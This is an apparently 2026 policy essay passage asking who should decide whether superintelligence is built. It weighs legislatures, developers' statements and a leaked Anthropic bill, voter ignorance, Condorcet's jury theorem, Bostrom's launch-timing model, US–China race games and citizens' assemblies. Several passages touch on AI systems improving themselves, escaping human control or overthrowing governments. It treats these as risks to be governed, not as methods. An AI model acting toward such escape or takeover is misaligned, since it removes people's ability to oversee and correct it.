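Legislators can also hear evidence that would be dangerous to publish, such as detailed results from tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies keep other evidence private for commercial reasons. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic said staff were asking whether some internal models could safely be released at all. Voters learn of such discussions through leaks, but a congressional committee can summon the people involved and question them in private.

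Secret evidence can be wrong, though. In October 2002 Congress authorised war with Iraq after intelligence briefings on weapons that turned out not to exist. Secrecy also makes it harder for legislators to give the explanation Pitkin requires, because they cannot show the decisive test results to voters who disagree.

A government may also lack people who can judge the evidence. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for governing frontier AI relies on a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for evaluating advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the blueprint's list of obligations is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. A law requiring companies to submit their models for evaluation next year will achieve little if the government has not yet hired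 the evaluators.

The strongest practical argument for leaving the decision to governments is that they can bargain with one another. Voters can vote for a worldwide ban, but they cannot negotiate mutual inspections with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. The UK Prime Minister's Office (November 2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham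 will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before the dedicated British AI bill that a parliamentary committee requested in September. This order makes some sense, since the leading developers are American and a British law would reach only part of what they do. But Parliament may then be asked to approve principles that governments have already negotiated. The four announced topics also concern safeguards and use. A country could honour principles on all four while its companies built superintelligence as fast as they could, unless "human control" turned out to rule out building it.

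### What the developers say about democratic control

The heads of the two best-known frontier developers both say they want something like this. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, "democratic coordination", and coordination with authoritarian governments.

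In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree among themselves on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise prevent this. The step is less democratic than it sounds, because "democratic" described the countries where the companies are based. By November, Amodei was describing the same step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and he had added an outline for legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and include measures to control the pace of the frontier as a whole.

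That month he also rejected the suggestion that people should hand their decisions to AI. Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Warns Against Human Surrender to AI, Backs Democratic Governance* quotes him as calling government by AI a "terrible idea", for the same reasons that autocracy is one. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". This is a good principle, and it applies to companies too, because a developer that builds first because legislatures are slow is choosing efficiency over legitimacy.

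Amodei's views on voters are easy to misreport. When he told CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that no one had elected him, he gave this as a reason for "responsible and thoughtful regulation", according to Fortune. Bolt (2026), in *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, discusses the exchange under a summary line that describes Amodei as explaining why voters shouldn't decide AI's future. CBS News' own account of the interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, includes no such statement. In it, he calls AI development "an experiment" that Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on.

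In a September 2026 interview quoted by Lovely, the CBS reporter Jo Ling Kent asked Amodei whether he would give up the technology to the government. He answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, was unsure about handing anything over, and thought the arrangement would be "the work of years". His fear is reasonable. Voters might be unable to remove a government with sole control of superintelligence, and defenders of representative government usually assume that voters can remove a government that decides badly.

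On November 30, the same day as Burnham's speech, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence in an OpenAI post. They argue that people might be unable to control a system vastly beyond human understanding, even if it shared human values perfectly. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

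OpenAI's post suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. Engineers can calculate it, but it can't be used to decide how much smarter than people an AI should be. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes read the post as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, but a limit that rises whenever the people who set it feel more confident depends heavily on who those people are.

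If developers set the limits, they decide how much risk everyone else should bear, and a company that refuses to join can ignore the limits. A national regulator could bind every company in its country and would answer to elected politicians, but it could do nothing about laboratories abroad. A treaty body would have the widest reach but take the longest to create. According to Castro, Altman told the United Nations Security Council in September that powerful AI should be under international oversight, which suggests that he sees a role for more than the companies. The most workable arrangement is probably for developers to propose technical measures and governments to choose the thresholds.

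### Building before anyone has agreed

Some critics agree that elected governments should decide but doubt that Amodei is sincere in saying so. Lovely argues that any legitimate democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a technology this powerful, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone. He notes that Amodei has written that "powerful AI", a system he likens to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could arrive as soon as 2027, while joint governance would take years. If both forecasts are right, the technology will exist before governments are ready to govern it. Lovely asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapon and was merely open to the idea that a government might have a say in its use.

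Financial interests strengthen the suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei said so. The company was preparing to go public and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. Even supposing Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf doesn't want the industry to police itself.

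On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators of AI models would have needed no licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

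Four months earlier, the company had asked for more government power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed that the government be able to block any that posed "unacceptable risks" in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research. If private bodies did the testing, the government would authorise and inspect them. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a hearing before a judge is one way to provide it. But a risk can be unacceptable long before it is imminent, and by the time a regulator could prove to a judge that it was imminent, it might be too late to prevent most of the harm.

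The clause on state laws is also hard to reconcile with the June position. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* said Congress should not override state law unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework, and that any override should be "surgical". After the leak, Anthropic said the draft's wording on this point was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Bad drafting could explain the clause, but it doesn't account for the higher bar for blocking a model, which would have favoured the company whatever the drafters intended.

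### The companies' reply, and how to test it

The companies can answer that they have asked for laws and not received them. Anthropic supported state laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety practices, and it has committed to letting outside evaluators work among its staff without waiting for Congress. Amodei writes that AI could go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses in the several years that a law can take. Inventors don't normally wait for a law before starting work, and no law has required AI companies to stop.

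They also deny that stopping would make the world safer. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would be lost. He thinks the danger depends on how developers build AI, so a careful leading company can influence others to adopt better practices. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

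Much of this is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but a weaker one to the question of who should decide. Democracies normally leave judgements about foreign powers, such as whether China would build superintelligence if America held back, to governments, which have diplomats and intelligence services. The lack of a law on superintelligence may mean only that legislators haven't got round to the subject, as Amodei's own complaint about Congress implies, so it doesn't amount to permission from the public.

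A developer's actions when it disagrees with a government are better evidence of its attitude than anything it publishes about democracy. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they would rather hold back than do certain things, but Anthropic's promise depends on what Anthropic believes about safety, and OpenAI's on a judgement about when control has been surrendered. A company that accepted democratic authority would let someone else make that judgement. For example, it could promise not to train a model past a stated threshold without approval from a regulator or legislature, and do so before anyone knew whether approval would be given.

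Lobbying is compatible with this, since companies know things legislators need to hear. But a company that trusted the process would publish its draft bills, so that voters and rivals could read them at the same time as congressional staff. It would support rules that could have delayed its own latest product, and it would leave stricter state laws alone until a federal law matched them. By these standards, the leaked bill counts against Anthropic. The embedded evaluators count in its favour because they let outsiders see things the company might prefer to hide, although it can withdraw this voluntary commitment.

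The hardest test of whether a company accepts the authority of elected governments would be a decision it opposed. If Congress forbade superintelligence while Anthropic and OpenAI still believed they could build it safely, the law would bind them in the United States whether or not they accepted the decision. A company that accepted it would argue publicly for repeal and keep its data centres where they were, while one that had wanted only the public's approval would look for another country to build in.

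## The case against letting public opinion decide

Elected governments cannot ignore their voters forever, so if most voters are wrong about superintelligence, the law may well end up wrong too. Some critics of public control think voters know too little about AI to judge it, or would use their power to forbid things that only a minority values. Others worry about the people who would die during a delay, or about countries that would keep building it anyway.

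### What voters know

A single vote almost never decides an election, so a sensible person may decide not to spend time learning about the issues. Economists call this rational ignorance. OpenStax's *Voter Participation and Costs of Elections* quotes the best-known statement of the idea, Anthony Downs's 1957 book *An Economic Theory of Democracy*.

Voters have little incentive to get their votes right, even on a question this important. Suppose a voter values her own life at $10 million and has a one in 100 million chance of casting the deciding vote on superintelligence. Even if the wrong result would certainly kill her, getting her vote right is worth only 10 cents to her. Downs concludes, in a passage that the economics blogger DBx (2017) reproduces, that because everyone reasons this way, an election "does not reflect the true consent of the governed". By his reasoning, a vote on superintelligence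 would not show the consent that supporters of the 2025 Statement want.

*When Ignorance Isn't Bliss* reports widespread ignorance among voters in the American presidential election of 2000, even though the contest was close and bitter. It also disputes the idea that voters can rely on shortcuts instead, such as following a party they trust. Party loyalty is an especially poor guide to superintelligence, since Steve Bannon, a Republican, and Susan Rice, a Democrat, signed the same statement on it.

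Bryan Caplan (2007), in *The myth of the rational voter*, argues that voters' shared mistakes are a bigger problem than their ignorance. If uninformed voters guessed at random, their mistakes would cancel out and the informed would decide. Caplan thinks voters instead make the same mistakes, and keep making them because voting on a false belief does the individual voter no harm. He argues, for example, that the public underrates the benefits of saving labour and is too gloomy about the economy's future. Voters with those biases might reject superintelligence because it would do their jobs, whether or not it was dangerous.

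The philosopher Jason Brennan draws the harshest conclusion in *Against Democracy* (2016), where he argues that nobody should have to live under the decisions of incompetent voters. He compares the electorate to a jury that convicts someone without following the evidence, and thinks nobody should have to accept such a verdict either. He is open to giving better-informed citizens more political power.

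That would require knowing whose judgement to trust, and well-informed people disagree widely about superintelligence. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (November 2025), Liron Shapira asked both men how likely a catastrophe was. Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at around 0.01 percent, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent if governments did not regulate. Caplan could measure the public's errors against what most economists believe, but there is no comparable consensus on superintelligence.

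Downs's arithmetic changes if voters care about other people. If the voter in the example valued every American's life as highly as her own, a correct vote would be worth about $34 million to her instead of 10 cents. Most people are somewhere in between. Downs was also writing about ordinary elections, so his argument counts against parliaments as well as referendums, because voters who know too little to judge superintelligence may also know too little to choose the legislators who will judge it.

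### When a crowd is wiser than its members

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a more hopeful result about juries in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of them correct. If each member is more likely than not to be right, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member. As the group grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right.

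If each person is right 55 percent of the time, the majority of a group of 11 is right about 63 percent of the time. The figure rises to about 84 percent with 101 people and over 99.9 percent with 1,001. Five independent experts who were each right 70 percent of the time would do no better by majority vote than the 101 amateurs.

The theorem can also work against the public. If each of the 101 is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and a bigger electorate does worse. The shared mistakes that Caplan describes could have this effect. Nobody knows whether each member of the public is more likely to be right or wrong about superintelligence, because nobody yet knows the correct answer.

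Real voters don't judge independently either. Suppose they all rely on the same news coverage, which is misleading one time in five. Each voter is right 60 percent of the time when the coverage is accurate and 35 percent of the time when it is misleading, or 55 percent of the time overall. But misleading coverage will almost always produce a mistaken majority, so even with 100 million voters, the majority will be right only 80 percent of the time.

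In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the idea that a large enough crowd is infallible results from unjustified premises. They also see a tension between competence and independence, because people often become competent by studying the same evidence, which makes them more likely to go wrong together. They still accept the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. The news example is consistent with this, since one voter is right 55 percent of the time, 101 voters about 78 percent and 100 million voters 80 percent. In an earlier paper (2012), they argue that education and deliberation, which hardly seem to matter in Condorcet's version, become important again under more realistic premises. In the example, better education would help if it stopped voters from believing misleading coverage.

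All this applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a particular system would escape control, and not to how much risk is worth taking.

### Majorities and private choices

In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley imagines a town that votes on everything anyone wants to build there. 80% of the residents are Catholic, and the 10% who are Muslim want to buy land for a mosque. Masley expects them to lose the vote because most of the town believes the mosque belongs to a false religion. He calls this homogenizing democracy, in which the majority decides what is good and makes everyone live by it. He prefers pluralist democracy, which gives people control over how they are governed but does not let them impose one way of life on their neighbours.

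Masley sees the same impulse in some campaigns against AI. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, yet opponents of data centres often claim that nobody is asking for them. Masley thinks that if a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care, those who like it should be able to keep it.

In *Against “Democratizing AI”* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that the demand rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources and is morally short-sighted. A newspaper doesn't need a public vote to choose its headlines, and a software company doesn't ordinarily need one to choose its product's features. Courts and regulators already deal with many of the choices that do harm others. Participation also takes time, so people who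 spend an evening on a consultation about chatbots can't spend it on something that may matter more.

A public that took control of AI to prevent extinction might also use that control to block systems for other reasons. Ball told Tegmark that he wouldn't worry if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether each new model would take over the world, because he expected every justice to say no. But he said a panel of union representatives and other interested parties might block the same model because it threatened jobs. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger. He said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, that companies make a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

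These are good arguments against banning chatbots but much weaker against banning superintelligence, and Masley more or less says so. He thinks people should have democratic control over whether their neighbours can get nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI might impose existential risks that citizens never agreed to. Catholics who dislike the mosque don't have to go in, but nobody could stay out of a world with superintelligence. Building it would itself impose a small minority's vision on everyone else, which a pluralist has good reason to oppose.

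Himmelreich's objections also lose force when a single decision could affect everyone's survival. A vote on whether to build superintelligence would not require the public to help design every AI product. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, observe that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. They describe eight common arguments against it as misconceptions that seem plausible at first.

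The liberty argument is most useful as a warning about drafting laws. Ball fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems that most people would want, such as one that solved the unsolved problems of mathematics and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. This fear seems reasonable, since the bill from Sanders and Casar covers systems that only match human performance.

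### People who cannot wait

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths, so refusing to build it is not safe either. Some critics liken building it to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease.

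Bostrom's simplest calculation assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At a 20-year-old's annual risk of death, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when *x* is below 97 percent.

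That calculation compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's basic model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the annual death rate today, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. With Bostrom's death rates and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, that threshold is about 19 percent. The wait is about eight months if the risk starts at 20 percent and about nine years if it starts at 50 percent.

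The best launch date for superintelligence differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them will not survive a long delay. Healthy and comfortable people can wait, and in most electorates they could outvote the rest. They might also keep postponing the launch. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to go in but balks at the cold water, and suggests that the people in charge might always be too young and healthy to feel any urgency. He thinks a moratorium that grew out of a popular movement against AI would be more likely to become permanent than one that officials adopted for practical reasons.

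The 97 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent. The simple model also assumes that 1,400 years of life are exactly 35 times as valuable as 40, although few people would risk their lives for that trade. In Bostrom's later models, which allow for this, the best waits are somewhat longer. Those models still count only people alive today. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even a very long delay could be justified if it made extinction less likely.

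In a discussion of the paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic pointed out that ordinary people also care about things other than how long they live. The reply was that the paper examines one moral perspective, which might form part of a more plausible view, without claiming it is the correct one.

According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end death, about 620 million people, roughly 7.5 percent of the world's population, would die because of the delay. If only people alive now count, and all count equally, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points. Tegmark, who thinks the danger is over 90 percent without regulation, could easily accept that trade,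 but Ball could not, because he thinks the whole danger is far below 7.5 percent.

The actual death toll would be lower, since no treatment reaches everyone on its first day and less powerful AI could save some of those lives in the meantime. Tegmark wants to keep developing controllable tools, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold and self-driving cars, which he believes could soon prevent more than a million road deaths a year.

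Bostrom's surgery comparison also helps the case for asking the public. A surgeon who is certain that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's consent, and building superintelligence would be an operation on everybody, including people who feel well. Some of those with the most to gain might refuse. Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although Bostrom's reasoning might suggest that he would want an earlier launch than a younger person would.

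There is a real danger that healthy voters will neglect the sick, as in any vote on health spending. The danger is greater across borders, because a poor farmer in Malawi would have no vote in an American referendum, though she has no say in OpenAI's decisions now either. It is also unclear how a preference for the status quo would affect the vote, since companies are currently free to build superintelligence. People who dislike change might oppose superintelligence because it would transform their lives, or oppose a ban because it would change the law.

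### Who would enforce a worldwide ban

A national vote to delay superintelligence would not bind rival countries. Ball's main criticism of the 2025 Statement is that making everyone wait could be more dangerous than the race. He argues that researchers cannot show superintelligence is safe without building and testing at least large parts of it. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do that work, which would create a monopoly, perhaps a "global governmental cartel", run by the same governments that already control armies and police. Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing* quotes Ball as calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, endorsed the criticism and called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter.

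Bostrom similarly worries that strict worldwide enforcement might require a powerful system of control that drifted towards totalitarianism, while looser enforcement might leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states. If each country exempted its own national security work, he adds, AI development would move from companies to armies, with less public oversight.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can agree on a goal before they agree on how to reach it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* summarises this as a defence of consensus statements, which can motivate others to work out the details. Alexander also questioned whether a ban would have to take the form Ball described and, according to Mowshowitz, asked why even that form would be worse than doing nothing. The question is fair because, if nobody intervenes, the first company or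 government to control a superintelligent system might have as much unchecked power as any cartel.

Ball narrowed the disagreement in his answer to Alexander. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had demanded that nobody ever build superintelligence, because he objected to the words "until proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, who had assumed that the Statement included the condition as a compromise for people like Ball. A permanent ban would not need an approved laboratory, but it would still need inspectors with access to the world's data centres, so some danger of concentrated power would remain.

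Tegmark proposes instead that governments regulate AI the way they regulate medicines and nuclear reactors. A company that wants to build a reactor must first calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, but it can choose its own design. Many companies can compete under such a rule, so nobody needs a monopoly. A law could forbid specific outcomes, such as a system overthrowing the government, without defining superintelligence.

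Ball replied that a regulator for something as general as AI would need very broad powers, and that rules written early tend to lock in mistaken assumptions. Another weakness of Tegmark's model is that there may be no way to test superintelligence on a small scale, as drug companies do when they try a new medicine on a few volunteers before selling it to millions. Safety standards would remove the monopoly that Ball fears, but they wouldn't solve this testing problem.

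Ball is less hostile to public opinion than this dispute might suggest. He reminded Tegmark that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and set up deliberative bodies to restrain it. But he has also told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that in a democracy the people are supposed to have an impulse and the government is supposed to react to it. On that view, public alarm about superintelligence should influence legislators, even if it should not determine the law.

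### Whether rivals must race

People who think a national decision to wait would be futile often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Landemore and Tang say it is more like a stag hunt. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag, but one who doubts the others may go after the hare.

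The table shows how one country ranks the possible outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The rival country ranks them the same way, with the roles reversed.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both countries wait | 3 | 4 |
| This country races and its rival waits | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 2 |
| This country waits and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in which of the top two outcomes ranks first. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country should race if its rival waits, because 4 is better than 3, and also if its rival races, because 2 is better than 1. Both countries therefore race, although both would be better off if neither did. In the stag hunt, a country should race if it expects its rival to race and wait if it expects its rival to wait.

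A country's choice in the stag hunt therefore depends on how much it trusts its rival. If the numbers measure how much each outcome is worth, the country should wait when it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to wait too. If being overtaken would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, it should wait only when it is more than 87.5 percent sure. A country can therefore race because it fears being overtaken, even if it would prefer that everyone wait.

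Whether the race to build superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether leaders expect to control it. If they do, each government may well prefer to build it first and alone. If they expect to lose control, they gain nothing by winning. Tegmark calls this second case a "suicide race" and doubts that the Chinese Communist Party would let a company build something that could overthrow it. His evidence is partly second-hand. He says Elon Musk warned senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence built in China would end up running the country, and that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month. The party clearly wants to stay in control, but it might conclude that its own engineers could keep the system obedient.

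If Landemore and Tang are right, the United States and China could slow down without a world authority to force them, provided each could see the other doing the same. The same would be true of AI companies, which now cite the race with China as a reason not to accept binding rules at home. A public vote to wait would send rivals a clearer signal than a private promise between leaders, but a country could still hold the vote and race in secret. Landemore and Tang therefore want verification and a witness that every side trusts, a role they would give to their proposed global citizens' assembly. Evaluators that the companies choose, applying risk thresholds that the companies set, would not reassure a rival government.

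## The case for citizens' assemblies

Supporters of citizens' assemblies think ordinary people could judge superintelligence well if they had time to study it. They would choose the members by lot, a method called sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices this way, and many countries still pick juries by lot. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes them. These assemblies dealt with subjects from drug policy to abortion.

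### How an assembly works

Organisers start by inviting far more people than they need, because most will refuse. In 2024, when Taiwan's government wanted advice on fraudulent online advertisements made with AI, it texted 200,000 random phone numbers. According to Tang, then digital minister, it chose 447 people to take part.

A second draw corrects for some groups volunteering more than others. Suppose 2,000 people volunteer for an assembly of 100, and 1,400 of them have degrees, although only 40 percent of adults do. The organisers would draw 40 members from the graduates and 60 from everyone else. They balance age, sex and region in the same way. For superintelligence, they could also balance opinions, so that supporters of a ban were not overrepresented.

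Members usually meet over several weekends and hear from experts who disagree. An assembly on superintelligence might question both Tegmark and Ball, whose estimates of the danger differ by a factor of thousands. Between hearings, members talk in small groups with a facilitator who stops anyone from dominating. In Taiwan, members sat at tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author persuaded the other nine.

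The members then draft recommendations, often with help from lawyers, and vote on each one. They send the results to the government or parliament that asked for them. In a well-designed process, that body has already promised to answer every recommendation by a fixed date and to give reasons for any it rejects.

A citizens' assembly produces a text that a legislature can use. A deliberative poll is better for measuring how opinions change, because participants answer questions before and after deliberating. They don't draft anything or try to agree.

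### Why supporters prefer assemblies to polls and referendums

As Frazier (2026) writes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, polls provide only broad indicators of how people might judge different proposals. Many respondents have never thought about the subject before being asked. Referendums give people more time to think, but little reason to use it. The voter in the earlier example had a one in 100 million chance of deciding the result. In an assembly of 101 people, her chance would be about one in 13 if the other 100 were each equally likely to vote either way. She would also have several weekends to consider the subject and experts to answer her questions.

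Referendum campaigns also favour whoever can pay for advertising, and AI companies can pay for a lot of it. Assembly members don't have to seek re-election or please donors, and nobody knows whom to lobby before the draw. Lobbying becomes easier once their names are known, so an assembly on superintelligence would need strict rules about contact with companies and campaigners.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are especially well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it will bear. This fits Hansson's division of labour between experts and politics. A hundred members of the public could say what odds of catastrophe they would accept in return for a cure for cancer, but they could not work out whether Tegmark or Ball is closer to the truth about those odds.

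### What deliberation does to opinion

The Stanford political scientist James Fishkin invented the deliberative poll in 1988. One of the largest in the United States, America in One Room, brought 523 people to Dallas in September 2019. According to Bzdek's *Can deliberation save democracy?*, they read briefings vetted by experts from both parties, then discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Some opinions changed a lot. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent, and Democratic support for giving newborn babies a government bond fell from 62 to 21 percent.

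Fishkin's laboratory has since run several deliberative polls on AI, most of them with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The first, in October 2023, was about how chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people in four countries took part, while a control group of 1,108 answered the surveys without deliberating. A 2024 event on AI agents had about 900 participants in five countries, according to Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed AI glasses.

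The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) compared how many participants at each event thought AI had a positive impact on their lives.

| Year | Country | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Brazil | 78% | 82% |
| 2023 | Spain | 66% | 75% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | United States | 50% | 54% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77% | 89% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76% | 88% |
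| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 76% | 84% |
| 2024 | India | 71% | 83% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 | United States | 38% | 47% |

All ten groups became more positive, but people can like a technology more after learning about it and still want tighter rules. The Americans who discussed AI glasses did both, so deliberation would not necessarily hurt the campaign for a ban. Opposition to having no rules for using the glasses in public rose from 48 to 65 percent. Some of the new opponents had been undecided, but support for having no rules also fell, from 36 to 24 percent. Opposition to letting the glasses decide when to record rose from 55 to 73 percent.

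The effects were mostly modest. Chang and colleagues used the 2023 control group to subtract changes that would have happened without the event. Of about three dozen proposals, participants' opinions moved measurably further than the control group's on seven in Brazil, eight in Germany and eleven in Spain. Chance alone would produce about two such results per country. In Brazil, the biggest effect was on support for chatbots using past conversations without telling the user, which fell by 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. News can change opinions more than a weekend of discussion does. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Americans who were positive about AI before deliberating fell by 12 percentage points, more than it rose in either American group during deliberation.

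Averages also don't show who changed their minds. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Polarization* that asking whether deliberation makes people more or less polarised misses whether it changes who agrees with whom. The arguments have probably had more influence when people change camps than when everyone shifts slightly in the same direction, which leaves the old camps intact.

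None of these events asked whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab event closest to a decision facing legislators was *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* in October 2025, where 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as housing and health care. At another event that autumn, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents. They were wary of using agents for medical and financial tasks, but less so if users had to approve the final step, according to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026). This preference for human approval might carry over to superintelligence, or it might disappear if participants heard that people could lose the power to approve what it does.

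Governments have mostly asked assemblies about narrower subjects too. Taiwan's assembly dealt with fraud, and a few months later the legislature passed a law requiring online platforms to verify their advertisers. This autumn about 65 Brussels residents are advising their regional government on responsible digital technology (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). Assemblies have therefore been tried many times on AI, but not on whether to build superintelligence.

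### Who comes, and who sets the question

People who give up a weekend to discuss AI may differ from people who decline. For the 2023 deliberative poll, the polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. About a third were interested, and fewer than one in ten took part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative and show that they resembled the control group. But everyone in the control group had also said they were interested, so the comparison cannot show whether either group resembled the two-thirds who were not.

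Weighting the results by age, sex and education helps only if, say, a young graduate who accepts the invitation thinks like one who refuses it. On superintelligence that seems doubtful. People who think politicians and technology companies have already decided everything have little reason to attend, and are probably more hostile to AI than those who attend. Organisers can reduce the problem by paying members, providing childcare and balancing the sample by opinion. A government could also make attendance compulsory, as many do for juries. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that a good random sample is still likely to represent the public better than an election or referendum with a low turnout. That is a fair point about turnout, but people who don't vote at least had the option.

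The organisers' power over the agenda is harder to limit. Meta picked the four countries for the 2023 event, and the participants discussed how chatbots should behave, on the assumption that companies would keep building them. An assembly asked "How fast should AI advance?" would start from a similar assumption, while one asked "How should the world prevent superintelligence?" would start from the opposite one. The choice of experts matters as much, because members who heard from five AI executives and one critic could reach a lopsided conclusion even if they were sincere and well informed.

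Organisers usually respond by having outsiders check the material. For the event on AI agents, academics and non-profit organisations vetted the briefings and some joined the panels of experts, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. A stronger safeguard would be to let each side write its own briefing, and let members call extra witnesses and reword the question. Governments could also hold several assemblies at once, with different organisers and experts. If they all reached the same conclusion, it would be hard to attribute that to the briefing.

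### What France did with its assembly's proposals

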